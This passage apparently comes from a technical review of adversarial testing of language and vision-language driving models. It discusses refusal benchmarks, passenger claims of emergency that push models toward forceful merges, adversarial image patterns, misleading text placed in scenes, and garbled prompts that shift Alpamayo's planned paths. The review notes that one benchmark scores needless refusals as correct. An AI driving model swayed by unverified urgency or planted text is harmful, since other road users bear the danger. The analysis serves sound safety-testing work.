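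If the passenger says "keep going" on the street with the stopped van, a good driver would slow down, look past the van into the crosswalk, and continue if nobody is there. This is neither a refusal nor plain obedience, so a test with only those two labels can't score it correctly. The refusal test would also count it as a success if a model politely declined the order and then planned a path straight through the crossing.

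Refusing a safe request is also an error. If a passenger feels ill and asks the car to pull over, it should comply, provided there is a safe place to stop. *DriveSafe* includes needless refusals among its 129 risks, but it scores every refusal as correct, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. One of the paper's examples of a potentially harmful question is whether a driver may overtake on the right when the left lane is blocked. In Britain, where traffic keeps left, drivers normally overtake on the right, so the useful answer is to explain when it is safe. A better test would pair each unsafe request with a similar safe one and require the model to tell them apart.

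Some of the listed risks are unrelated to refusal. For example, labeling answers as "refused" or "complied" cannot detect slow responses under heavy computing load.

Readers could infer too much about reasoning modules from the refusal rates. The narrower finding that carries over is that general safety training does not reliably teach a model to recognise danger in a request phrased as everyday driving talk. A module that takes spoken orders could inherit this weakness from the language model it is built on, although training on driving data might reduce it. Jailbreak research also covers a model built for driving, so developers can't assume that training on driving data makes a model refuse reliably.

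### Choosing a manoeuvre from a description

A test can avoid the problem with refusals by making the model choose what the car should do. *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Bao, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B on written descriptions of four everyday situations: merging onto a freeway, letting another vehicle merge, following a cyclist, and approaching a pedestrian near a crosswalk. For each, the model had to pick an aggressive, neutral or conservative option and explain its choice. For merging onto the freeway, the aggressive option was to accelerate even if traffic had to brake hard, and the conservative one was to slow down and join behind.

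Each situation came in 1,500 versions with different weather, speeds, distances, road users and passenger urgency. The researchers wrote the prompts in English, Chinese and French. They then fitted an ordered logit model, a standard statistical method for choices that have a natural order. It gives each case a score, which is a weighted sum of its factors, and converts the score into a probability for each option:

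chance of the aggressive option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score − threshold))

A higher score means more caution. The researchers rescaled the factors so that an average case scores zero. With the fitted threshold of −2.195 for merging, an average case has a 10% chance of a forceful merge. Raising the passenger's urgency by one standard deviation, a little less than one step on a three-step scale, lowers the score by 1.982 and raises that chance to 45%.

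This result matters most for adversarial testing because the top step on the scale is a trip to hospital, and the model cannot check whether the passenger needs one. A passenger could therefore push the model towards a manoeuvre that makes other drivers brake hard just by claiming an emergency, without a jailbreak or technical skill. Rain had an even stronger effect in the other direction, so the models did take some relevant conditions into account.

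In all three situations that the researchers could analyse this way, GPT-4o chose the conservative option more often than the average of the other two models. It was not the most cautious when following a cyclist, where the researchers report that Llama chose only the conservative option. The language of the prompt also changed the choices. Switching from English to French raised the chance of a forceful merge by about 14 percentage points, by the paper's rule of thumb for converting its estimates. French prompts also made the models less willing to let another vehicle merge. The effect of Chinese is less clear, because the paper's table and text give opposite directions for it in the yielding situation. The researchers translated the prompts back into English and found the meaning almost unchanged, which makes poor translation a less likely explanation for the differences. A developer who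 tests a car's language model only in English may therefore be testing it in the language in which it is most cautious.

Near the crosswalk, the models almost always chose the neutral option, which was to slow down but keep moving and watch what the pedestrian does. GPT-4o and Llama chose it every time. The models almost never chose the more careful option, which was to slow significantly or stop and let the pedestrian cross, including in versions with a child walking towards the crosswalk. Bao and colleagues interpret the preference for the neutral option as a shared emphasis on pedestrian safety, but it is hard to call that option cautious when a more careful one was available.

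The paper appeared in August 2026, but its models date from 2024 and early 2025. The method would be easy to apply to newer models, though the percentages would probably change.

### Different risk levels for the same scene

Models also disagree about how dangerous a scene is, as Carvalho, Kenji and colleagues found in *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026). They took 16 seven-second excerpts from real urban drives, each centred on a moment when a pedestrian was close to the car. Software turned each excerpt into a second-by-second record of the car's motion, the detected objects and their distances, the road and the weather. Three models read these records and had to answer in numeric codes, including a risk level from 0 (none identified) to 6 (critical).

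GPT-4o, which also received camera images, reported higher risk on average than the two text-only models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat. It also rated more scenes at level 4 or above, which the researchers treat as high risk. All three models named pedestrians most often as the main danger, as expected from how the researchers picked the scenes. The second most common answer was a rear-end collision for DeepSeek-Chat, a conflict with something alongside the car for GPT-4o mini, and the density of traffic for GPT-4o.

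The researchers combined the differences in risk level, high-risk warnings, cited evidence and main danger into one disagreement score for each scene. Disagreement was low in five scenes, medium in six and high in five.

The paper describes the inputs as identical, but only the written record and the instructions were the same. The images may explain why GPT-4o reported more risk, which could be tested by running GPT-4o on the same scenes without them. Repeated runs would help separate real differences between the models from each model's ordinary variation. There is no correct risk level to compare the answers with, so the study measures inconsistency rather than error.

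Inconsistency is still a problem for anyone connecting such a model to a car. If the planner brakes at level 4, replacing the language model changes when the car brakes, even though the planner's code stays the same. Scenes with high disagreement are also sensible places to begin an adversarial test. The evidence in them probably supports more than one reading, and an attacker may need to add very little to make the model choose the wrong one.

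### Searching for unstable answers

Varying prompts by hand is slow. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) automates the work with adaptive stress testing, a method researchers had already used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A search program changes the test conditions step by step and gets a reward when the system under test behaves worse.

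The language models in this study acted as drivers in a simple highway simulator. They received a text description of the surrounding cars and replied with one of five actions: merge left, merge right, accelerate, decelerate or do nothing. The search froze the simulation at one moment, so the traffic stayed the same while the description changed. To imitate a failed sensor, the program could remove the cars' positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes. It could also add noise to the numbers, shuffle the order of the details, drop the worked examples from the prompt, or switch between instructions to drive conservatively and aggressively.

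At least one of the four kinds of sensor data had to remain, which leaves 15 combinations. The noise, the order, the examples and the driving style each have two settings, so there are 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 possible prompt settings for every frozen scene. The researchers asked for five answers under each setting they visited and measured how much the answers varied. One of their measures is entropy:

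entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers that chose a given action. The score is 0 when all five answers are the same and 1 when all five are different. Three answers to accelerate, one to decelerate and one to do nothing give 0.59. The program used Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more tries on sequences of changes that have already made the answers less stable, but still tries some others.

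The models were small and open. In the full searches, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) gave at least three different actions in its five answers under about 60% of the settings. Dolphin 3.0 (8 billion) did so under just over 50%, and Qwen 3 (8 billion) under 24%. In the scene the researchers show in detail, Llama was about as likely to accelerate as to brake.

These figures include the ordinary randomness of the models' output, and the paper gives no matching figure for unaltered prompts. They also mix changes that an adversary could cause with changes that only a developer could make. Dirt on a lens can remove sensor data, for example, but nobody outside the company can delete the worked examples from the prompt. The results of developer-only changes may be more useful to a developer, because they show whether a harmless edit to the prompt will alter the driving.

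The search looks less effective than the paper suggests. When it visited a quarter of the settings, it found an average of 26 unstable ones per scene, about a quarter of the 105 found by the full search. A random selection would have done about as well. The shorter search does estimate the overall share of unstable settings accurately, and it may reach the worst setting sooner, which these counts don't measure.

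### Attacks through the image

A driving VLM also reads images, which an attacker can alter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented one such attack, ADvLM, in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. It adds a faint pattern to the camera image. They observed that earlier attacks on VLMs used one fixed image and one fixed question. In a car, both change. One passenger says "turn left at the intersection" and another says "turn left ahead", while a van that fills a tenth of the image now may fill a third of it two seconds later. A pattern that fools the model on one frame with one wording may therefore fail when either changes.

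ADvLM therefore looks for a single pattern that works across many combinations. A language model writes alternative wordings of each instruction, and the attack selects frames that draw the target model's attention to different parts of the scene. It then adjusts the pattern to maximise

Σ log *p*(wrong answer | frame with pattern, wording)

over all the selected frames and wordings. The sum rewards a pattern that works moderately well everywhere over one that works perfectly in a single case.

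With full access to the model, the attack lowered the overall answer score by up to 16.97% on DriveLM and 9.64% on Dolphins. Without access to the model's parameters, the largest drop was 7.49%. DriveLM takes one image at a time, so the 16.97% drop was measured under changes of wording and simulated shifts in viewpoint, but not across a sequence of frames.

These figures are drops in a score, not breach rates. The DriveLM score combines accuracy, a chatbot's grade, matching and the quality of the language, so an answer can lose marks for bad prose as well as for bad driving. An older, simpler attack lowered the language score more than ADvLM did, by 17.96% against 13.20%. The researchers argue that this counts in ADvLM's favour, since a driver is less likely to notice a wrong answer if it is fluent. That is reasonable, but it also shows that a combined score is a poor measure of danger.

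The second attack is simpler to carry out because it uses readable words. In *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) placed misleading text in traffic images, either on background elements such as buildings or on moving objects such as vehicles. A language model wrote the text by giving a false answer to a question the target model would be asked.

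Misleading text should transfer between models better than pixel patterns do, because VLMs learn to process words in an image much as they process words in a prompt. When the text in the image closely matches the question, the model may rely on it more than on the rest of the picture. The targets were general-purpose VLMs such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which can read text in images without special training.

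In an early comparison, answers to images with misleading text had an exact-match score of 0.07, against 0.35 and 0.37 for two pixel attacks designed on other models. The text also altered the image less overall. However, the pixel attacks were more damaging by two other measures, which compare the wording of an answer with that of the correct one. This is probably because a false answer can be worded much like a true one. For example, "the light is green" shares most of its words with "the light is red", so confusing them would barely lower the score, even though the mistake could be fatal.

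The models in both papers are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The two conditions that ADvLM set are still useful for judging newer attacks. A study that reports success on one frame with one wording has not yet shown that the attack would keep working for the time a car takes to pass a sign.

### From an answer to a movement

These tests are good at finding faulty judgement because they are cheap enough to repeat with one thing changed at a time. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that running all 240 settings on 20 scenes takes 24,000 answers and can cost more than $100. No trial with vehicles could compare so many conditions at that price. If changing only the passenger's story or the language makes a model more likely to favour forcing its way into traffic, that defect is worth finding before anyone connects the model to a steering system.

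Judging only the model's answer doesn't test whether the car can physically carry it out. The pedestrian cases that Bao and colleagues drew from include a car travelling at 50 km/h with the pedestrian 10 metres ahead. At that speed, the car reaches the pedestrian's position in 0.7 seconds, and it needs about 12 metres to stop even when braking hard at 8 m/s². The model can get full marks for caution by choosing to yield, even though the car cannot stop in time. Any mistake happened several seconds earlier, before the moment the test shows.

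An answer also passes through other software before it affects the car, so a bad answer may not change how the car moves. The researchers point out that a planner may shorten or soften an aggressive choice to keep a minimum distance, in which case the car's behaviour reflects the planner's limits more than the model's judgement. A VLA's written answer may also not match its path, so a good answer can accompany a bad path.

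A small trial by Chakraborty and colleagues suggests that the connection between a model's answers and its driving can be loose. They had searched frozen traffic situations, and they used the results to choose prompts that should make Qwen drive badly. They then let it drive for ten episodes with the simulator running. Some of the prompts led to crashes, but the researchers report that causing crashes consistently was difficult, partly because the new traffic situations did not closely match the frozen ones.

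## Tests on recorded drives that measure the planned path

A recorded drive lets a tester measure the path a model plans without building a simulator. For the street with the stopped van, the tester replays the camera images and the car's recent motion, and the model writes its reasoning trace and plans a path. The tester then adds noise or fog to the same images, runs the model again and compares the two results. The recorded-scene phase of *ReasonBreak* uses the same method, but with garbled commands instead of damaged images.

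Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded clips. They disturbed each clip in eight ways, which gives 15,968 pairs of clean and disturbed runs. Their second paper, *When and How Severely* (2026), analyses the same runs by type of scene, so the two papers count as one body of evidence. Both researchers work for NVIDIA, the model's developer. The model and clips are public, so outsiders can repeat the test, but the frame-by-frame logs are internal.

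### How far the paths moved

The papers measure the path in two ways. The first is the error, the mean distance from the path the human driver took (ADE). The second is the displacement between the model's own clean and disturbed paths:

displacement = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₆₄²)

Here *d*₁ to *d*₆₄ are the distances between the two paths at the 64 points. The result is in metres, but it is larger than the typical gap between the paths, which dividing by 8 gives. For example, if the disturbed path runs 1 m to the side of the clean one all the way along, the displacement is √64, or 8 m.

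The trace changed in 5,443 pairs, or 34%. The mean displacement was 21.8 m in those pairs and 4.1 m in the rest, or typical gaps of about 2.7 m and 0.5 m. *Lost in Fog* describes a displacement above 5 m as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed, but 5 m is a typical gap of only about 0.6 m. The errors confirm that the gaps between paths are smaller than the displacements. Each path is about 2 m from the recorded one on average, so two paths can be at most about 4 m apart on average, but the mean displacement over all pairs is about 10 m.

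| Disturbance | Mean error (2.00 m when clean) | Traces changed | Displacement above 5 m | Share of those in which the trace changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% |
| Noise 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% | 60.1% |
| Noise 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| Noise 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% |
| Darker (0.4 × brightness) | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% |
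| Brighter (1.6 × brightness) | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% | 72.8% |
| Light fog (about 500 m visibility) | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% |
| Heavy fog (about 100 m visibility) | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% |

The noise level is the standard deviation of a random change to each pixel. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a noise level of 50 changes about a third of the pixels by more than 50.

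The mean error rose by at most 0.30 m, although most paths moved noticeably under heavy noise. Many of the disturbed paths must therefore have been about as close to the human driver's path as the clean ones. The mean error can't show which of the shifts were dangerous.

The researchers used the same random seed for the clean and disturbed runs, which they say keeps ordinary sampling variation out of the comparison, but some variation remains because a tiny change in the image can change one randomly chosen word and then the rest of the trace. This may explain why noise of 10 changed 18% of the traces while the error barely changed. Repeated runs on the clean images would show how much of the change in the traces is ordinary variation.

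### A changed trace as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested a simple alarm that goes off whenever the trace changes by even one word. They counted a displacement above 5 m as an unsafe event. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Displacement above 5 m | 5 m or less |
|---|---|---|
| Trace changed (alarm) | about 4,530 | about 910 |
| Trace identical (no alarm) | about 2,470 | about 8,050 |

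When the alarm went off, it was right 83% of the time. But it missed 35% of the large displacements, because the model moved the path but repeated its earlier explanation word for word. The false-alarm rate rose from 4% of the small displacements at noise 10 to 27% at noise 70.

The 83% would not hold in normal driving. Large displacements made up 44% of the test pairs because the researchers had damaged every disturbed image. If only 1% of moments on the road involved a large displacement, and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 6% of alarms would be real.

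A car on the road also has no clean copy of a foggy image to compare with. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest comparing each trace with the one before it, or training a small classifier to recognise traces that accompany bad paths, but they tested neither method. The first would need a way to ignore changes caused by real events on the road, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

The amount of text that changed was almost useless for predicting how far the planned path moved. Among the pairs with changed traces, the correlation between word overlap and displacement was −0.027, where 0 means no linear relationship. Displacement was about the same whether a trace shared almost no words with the original or half of them. This makes sense for such short texts, since replacing "stop" with "proceed" changes one word and reverses the decision.

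The two papers disagree about what the changes mean. *Lost in Fog* reports that 98.9% of them altered an action word or an object, and that rewording alone was negligible. *When and How Severely* reports that 71% kept the same category of action, and calls many of them paraphrases. Both counts could be right if most changes swapped the object and kept the action, but then "paraphrase" would be the wrong word. A trace that names the van instead of the pedestrian has lost something important, even if it still says "slow down".

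### Does the trace steer the path?

An alarm can work even if the trace has no effect on the path. Fog that hides a pedestrian can change the trace and the path separately, because the model uses the images for both. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational for this reason. When they stopped the model from writing a trace, the average error rose from 2.06 m to 2.33 m. This suggests that writing a trace helps, but it doesn't show that the path depends on the content of the trace.

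To test that, a researcher has to change the trace and leave the images alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving VLAs, including R1, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They replaced parts of each model's own trace and had the model plan a path from the edited version. They also reworded each trace without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of that rewording, so the remaining shift in the path reflected the change in meaning.

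When they rewrote R1's decision into a different one, such as nudging right instead of left, the path moved by an average of 0.48 m more than it did after a harmless rewording. Pasting in a decision from another scene moved it by only 0.07 m. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.24 m. So the trace has some influence on R1's path, but the images have far more. In the fog and noise tests, the typical gap in pairs with changed traces was 2.7 m, so the damaged images probably moved most of those paths directly. (The two studies use different clips and slightly different averages, so the comparison is rough.)

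The newer Alpamayo 1.5 responded more consistently. All three kinds of changed decision moved its path, by 0.48 to 0.64 m. This counts against the conclusion in *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) that this model's path never depends on its trace. *CausalDriveBench* based that conclusion on a single scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light. Five contradictory traces were inserted, including one stating that the light had turned red, and the planned path stayed nearly the same each time.

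Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited traces match their paths. R1's path ended on the side given in its trace in 59 of 121 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. The path of another model, AutoVLA, matched its trace in 187 of 202 scenes from a different dataset.

The R1 figure may exaggerate the mismatch. The check only tests whether the path ends to the left or right of the car's initial heading, and Alpamayo's traces often describe small nudges within a lane. On a bend with a radius of 1 km, a car at 54 km/h moves 4.6 m sideways in 6.4 seconds just by following the road. A correct nudge to the left on a right-hand bend would therefore count as a contradiction. Measuring movement relative to the lane would show whether the figure is too high.

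*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gives examples of the opposite failure. When testers added a small sideways offset to a driving model's text input, its reasoning stayed correct but its planned path became wildly wrong. An alarm triggered by changes in the reasoning trace would miss such cases.

### A noise limit for each kind of scene

A developer might want to state how much camera noise a model can tolerate. *When and How Severely* defines the limit as the highest tested noise level at which the mean error stays within 15% of its clean value:

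mean error with noise < 1.15 × mean error when clean

The limit was 50 across all the clips. The researchers also calculated a limit for each kind of scene. Six kinds had at least 30 clips, and for four of those the limit was 70, the highest level they tested.

| Scene | Clips | Increase that 15% allows | Noise limit | 95% interval for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 0.20 m | 50 | 10 to 70 |
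| Following a vehicle | 475 | 0.26 m | 50 | 30 to 70 |
| Passing | 177 | 0.23 m | 70 | 30 to 70 |
| Right turn | 40 | 0.47 m | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 0.37 m | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Intersection | 344 | 0.32 m | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Nudge to the right | 7 | 0.29 m | 30 | 30 to 70 |

The researchers conclude that a single limit of 50 is too strict for those four kinds of scene, but the evidence is thin. Among the clips with a scene label, the mean error at noise 70 was 2.214 m, just above the 2.209 m allowed by the budget. If the error had been 5 mm smaller, the overall limit would also have been 70, and there would have been no gap between it and the limit for those scenes. The researchers say the gap persists with a budget of 20%, but on these figures the overall limit would then be 70, and no scene could exceed it because they tested no higher noise level.

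The intervals come from randomly resampling the clips and recalculating the limit 10,000 times. The stop-signal limit came out at 70 in only 56.2% of these resamples, and the intersection limit in 58.0%. The limits for passing (86.6%) and right turns (97.5%) look more stable, but there were only 40 right-turn clips. Their error fell under noise, which the researchers attribute to the small sample.

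A percentage budget also favours scenes that the model already handles badly. The clean error was 2.47 m at stop signals and 1.31 m in lane keeping, so a 15% budget allows nearly twice as many extra metres at stop signals. *Lost in Fog* lists stop signals among the most vulnerable scenes, with their error rising by up to 0.36 m. But the second paper lists them among the most tolerant, because that increase is just within the 0.37 m that the budget allows.

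Priyadershi and Frtunikj explain the tolerance differently. They argue that traffic lights and crossing vehicles stand out enough to remain visible through noise, while keeping to a lane or squeezing past a parked vehicle requires precise distances. That is plausible and fits the seven clips of nudging right, but seven clips can't establish much. A fixed allowance in metres would be a useful check. It would also suit the street with the van better, since the space beside the van is the same however inaccurate the model was to begin with.

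### Six bands, and why stop signals stand out

The noise limit says when the average error becomes too large, but not how bad the worst cases are. To describe those, the researchers took the 5,443 pairs with changed traces and fitted a Gaussian mixture model to their displacements. This method describes a set of numbers as a blend of several bell curves. A standard score that penalises extra curves favoured six:

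| Band | Mean displacement | Typical gap between paths | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 m | 0.7 m | 35% |
| C1 | 16.0 m | 2.0 m | 31% |
| C2 | 29.4 m | 3.7 m | 17% |
| C3 | 47.2 m | 5.9 m | 11% |
| C4 | 76.0 m | 9.5 m | 4% |
| C5 | 124.2 m | 15.5 m | 1% |

The bands could come from a single smooth distribution, although the researchers interpret them as evidence that failures come in distinct kinds. Displacements can't be negative and a few are very large, so their distribution has a long tail on one side, and fitting even a smooth tail can take several bell curves. The bands are still a convenient way to count large displacements, which can't be seen in an average. Among pairs with changed traces, noise of 70 and extra brightness had similar mean displacements (23.3 m and 21.0 m), but 7.5% of the noise cases were in the top two bands, compared with 4.9% of the brightness cases.

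At stop signals, 11.8% of the pairs with changed traces (roughly 71 of 602) were in the top two bands, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping (roughly 13 of 450). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even though up to eight pairs come from the same clip.

This is probably because a car at a stop signal can take two very different paths. Suppose it approaches at 20 km/h. On the clean path it brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after about 5 m, and on the disturbed path it continues at the same speed. After 6.4 seconds the two paths end 30 m apart, and the displacement is about 130 m, in the top band. A lane-keeping path that runs a metre off centre has a displacement of only 8 m.

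This is how stop signals can have both a loose noise limit and a large share of severe cases. The average error stays within its allowance, but each reversed decision is a large error. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose reporting both numbers for each kind of scene, which they call a two-dimensional safety envelope. For example, passing and stop signals both have a noise limit of 70, but the share of severe cases is 3.3% for passing and 11.8% for stop signals.

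The two numbers come from slightly different tests, however. The limit uses only noise, while the severe share pools all eight disturbances, including fog, which affected stop signals particularly badly. The severe share also leaves out every pair in which the path moved but the trace stayed the same. A developer would have to count those pairs too to learn how often noise causes a severe displacement.

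Displacement is also a poor guide to harm. Stopping unnecessarily at a green light on an empty road produces a large displacement but may hurt nobody, while a small shift towards the van could be dangerous. The researchers say they used the top bands only as a stand-in for severity because they had no data on collisions or near misses.

### Random noise and chosen patterns

A noise limit of 50 or 70 does not measure how well the model resists an attacker. Random noise raises some pixel values and lowers others, and much of it cancels out when a network combines neighbouring pixels. In a white-box attack, all the changes can push the path in the same direction, so much smaller changes may be enough to alter it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj left out such attacks because they wanted to study conditions that occur in routine driving.

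Even for routine driving, the disturbances are simplified. The researchers generated them by computer and applied them separately to each frame, whereas dirt on a lens stays in the same place and real fog drifts and thickens with distance. Some newer tests use data from real conditions. ObsDriveBench, for example, uses camera, lidar and radar data from fog, rain, snow and low light, according to *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

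### How other models compare

Results from one model can't show whether language models make driving more or less robust. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, compared seven systems on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, two of which (UniAD and VAD) have no language model. They damaged the sensor data in six ways and the text prompts in five, and measured the path error and the share of planned paths that would collide with something over the next three seconds. The results for motion blur show the largest contrast:

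| System | Error, clean | Error, blurred | Collisions, clean | Collisions, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 1.18 m | 0.13% | 1.18% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.96 m | 0.22% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.77 m | 0.29% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | 0.53 m | 0.18% | 0.22% |

UniAD's error nearly doubled while its collision rate rose ninefold, so the average path error can greatly understate an increase in danger. The systems with language models were steadier here. In darkness, however, the error of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM rose by about half, a larger proportion than UniAD's. RoboDriveVLM is the researchers' own system. They rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA from published descriptions, so the results for those two may differ from those of the originals.

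A steady result can also mean that a model makes little use of its camera images. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 VLMs on questions about driving scenes, with clean images, 15 kinds of damaged image and no image at all. Without images, the models often gave plausible answers and scored about as well as they did with clean ones. In the original dataset, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's next move, so a model could do well by guessing. The researchers rebalanced the questions for their own test, DriveBench. It scores answers rather than paths, but path tests also need a check without images. OpenEMMA, for example, also receives five seconds of the car's past speed and curvature, which may be enough to plan a passable path on a straight road. R1 passes this check because blanking its cameras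 moved its path by more than 3 m.

Damaged prompts caused a different problem. When Liao and colleagues inserted malicious text, the full version of RoboDriveVLM, which also uses lidar and radar, failed to produce a usable path for 2,916 of 5,689 frames. Its collision rate fell from 0.14% to 0.10%, because a path that doesn't exist can't hit anything. The researchers anticipated this and multiplied the collision ratio by a penalty:

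score = (collision rate when damaged ÷ collision rate when clean) × (1 + share of unusable outputs)

The result was 101%, where 100% means no change from clean inputs. By this score, a system that had no plan for half of the frames was almost as safe as before. The penalty can at most double the score, which is too little when the missing output is the planned path. Reporting unusable outputs as a separate rate or counting each one as a breach would avoid this problem.

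## Tests in closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop test, the model can correct its earlier errors or add to them. Suppose that, on the street with the stopped van, every new plan puts the car 10 cm closer to the van than it should be. A simple formula covers both outcomes:

next offset = *g* × current offset + *b*

Suppose each plan adds an error *b* to the car's offset from its proper line, and *g* is the share of the existing offset that remains after the model corrects its course. If *b* is 0.1 m and *g* is 0.8, the car settles half a metre from the line. If *g* is 1, the model never corrects, and the car is 2 m off after 20 plans. If *g* is 1.1, each plan enlarges the existing offset, and the car is 5.7 m off after 20 plans. Recorded drives can be used to estimate *b*, but *g* can be measured only when the car follows the model's plans.

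Open-loop and closed-loop results can differ on whether a system has become safer. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving via Distilled Planner* (2026) gives an example from DiffusionDrive, a planner without a language model. Training on one set of adversarial scenes gave it a lower collision rate in open-loop replays than any other training set did. In closed loop, however, it crashed in 38.8% of runs after that training, compared with 37.5% before. *KG-ASG* (2026), which generates traffic scenes designed to cause collisions, warns against comparing attack rates from the two kinds of test. It reports that closed-loop rates are usually lower because the car can brake, steer or change its timing.

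Closed-loop tests also show that some models drive badly even without an attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested four driving VLMs in CARLA, using a second model to translate their outputs, success rates ranged from about 3% to 13%. Changing the translating model lowered the success rate for Dolphins from 10.0% to 2.7%. An attack can cause few additional failures in such a system, and a crash during the attack might have happened anyway. A closed-loop breach rate therefore needs to be compared with a run of the same scene without the attack.

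### Garbled text on recorded and simulated drives

Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. They garbled only the text input, which a person could still read. On the 195 recorded samples, with up to 100 tries each, the breach rates were:

| What changed | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trace: main object | 76.5% | 43.6% |
| Trace: relation of the object to the car | 88.9% | 62.6% |
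| Trace: implied risk | 85.0% | 52.0% |
| Trace: planned action | 83.2% | 42.9% |
| Trace: overall meaning | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Trace at least twice as long | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| No trace | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Planned path | 33.6% | 11.5% |

The next test, in NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim, used 50 clips rebuilt from real recordings and applied random corruptions instead of a search. The path breach rates were 72% for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5.

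The paper's abstract puts the highest reasoning rate, 89%, and the highest path rate, 72%, in one sentence. A reader could easily take them for two results of one experiment, but they have almost nothing in common:

| | The 89% | The 72% |
|---|---|---|
| What the test scored | One field of the written trace | The car's position |
| Cases | 195 recorded samples | 50 simulated clips |
| Corruptions | Up to 100 per sample, until one worked | One at random per model run |
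| Who decided | A language model | A distance threshold of 0.5 m |

In a like-for-like comparison, Alpamayo 1's path rate more than doubled in simulation. It is unclear whether the rates for altered meaning in its traces fell, because the paper reports two conflicting ranges.

Part of that rise comes from the threshold, which differs from the 1 m used on recorded drives. With a 1 m threshold, the simulated path rates fall to 58% and 34%, still well above the 34% and 12% on recorded drives. The simulated test also counts any bad stretch of the drive instead of averaging over a whole planned path.

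Accumulated errors probably explain much of the rest. On recorded drives, successful path searches on Alpamayo 1 took about 19 tries on average. If the vulnerable third of the drives were equally easy to attack, a single random corruption would have worked on only about 2% of all drives. The 72% rate from random corruptions in simulation therefore looks more like the result of many small errors adding up than of one powerful input. The researchers subtract the deviation of a clean run so that the simulator's ordinary variation doesn't count as a breach, but this may not remove all of that variation.

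The researchers also varied the corruption. On recorded drives, the path rate for Alpamayo 1 rose from 15% with 12 tokens of text to 34% with 29 tokens and 53% with 51 tokens. The severity of the corruption mattered less, with a path rate of 25% at the mildest setting and 39% at the strongest. Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, and corrupting those gave a path rate of 12.4%, close to the 11.5% for its main text.

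The 29 tokens match the length of the models' default prompt, and for Alpamayo 1.5 the paper labels the corrupted text as system and user text. Developers normally write the system text. If much of the corrupted text was fixed wording written by developers, a bad microphone could not have garbled it, and the results would apply to a narrower set of faults than the paper's account of speech recognition suggests.

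### From a moved path to a collision

On recorded drives, successful path attacks raised the collision rate by 5.8 percentage points for Alpamayo 1 and by 10.7 points for Alpamayo 1.5. A collision means the planned path runs into the recorded position of another road user. The attacks succeeded on about 66 of the 195 samples for Alpamayo 1 and about 22 for Alpamayo 1.5, so the increases amount to about four and two extra collisions.

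Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made Alpamayo 1.5 harder to attack but more dangerous once an attack succeeds. The counts are too small to support the claim that it became more dangerous. Apart from the path attacks, five kinds of attack in the table raised the newer model's collision rate, by 1 to 6 points, and each increase amounts to about one sample.

Altered reasoning had even less effect on safety. When attacks changed the meaning of Alpamayo 1's traces, its collision rate fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points, again a difference of about one or two samples.

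In simulation, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added only three or four collisions, although 36 of the 50 clips counted as path breaches. In most breaches, the car deviated without hitting anything. Corrupted text also made wrong-lane and off-road incidents begin 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average. Alpamayo 1.5 left the road so often with clean text that some corruptions lowered its off-road rate, a result that reflects the high baseline rate more than the effect of the attack.

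### Clean but malicious instructions

The same researchers also gave the models malicious instructions in correct English, both blatant and plausible. Both models largely ignored them. The mean path error was between 0.84 and 0.88 m, compared with 0.93 m for neutral text, and the changes in meaning scored no more than 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers added typing errors, the path breach rate was 35% for malicious text and 34% for neutral text.

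This suggests the form of the text affected the models more than its meaning did. A misspelt word splits into unusual tokens that the model has probably seen in few training examples, and this may be enough to disturb its output. But the comparison is uneven, because the corrupted instructions had up to 100 tries per sample, while the malicious instructions without typing errors had one.

### Instructions that contradict the route

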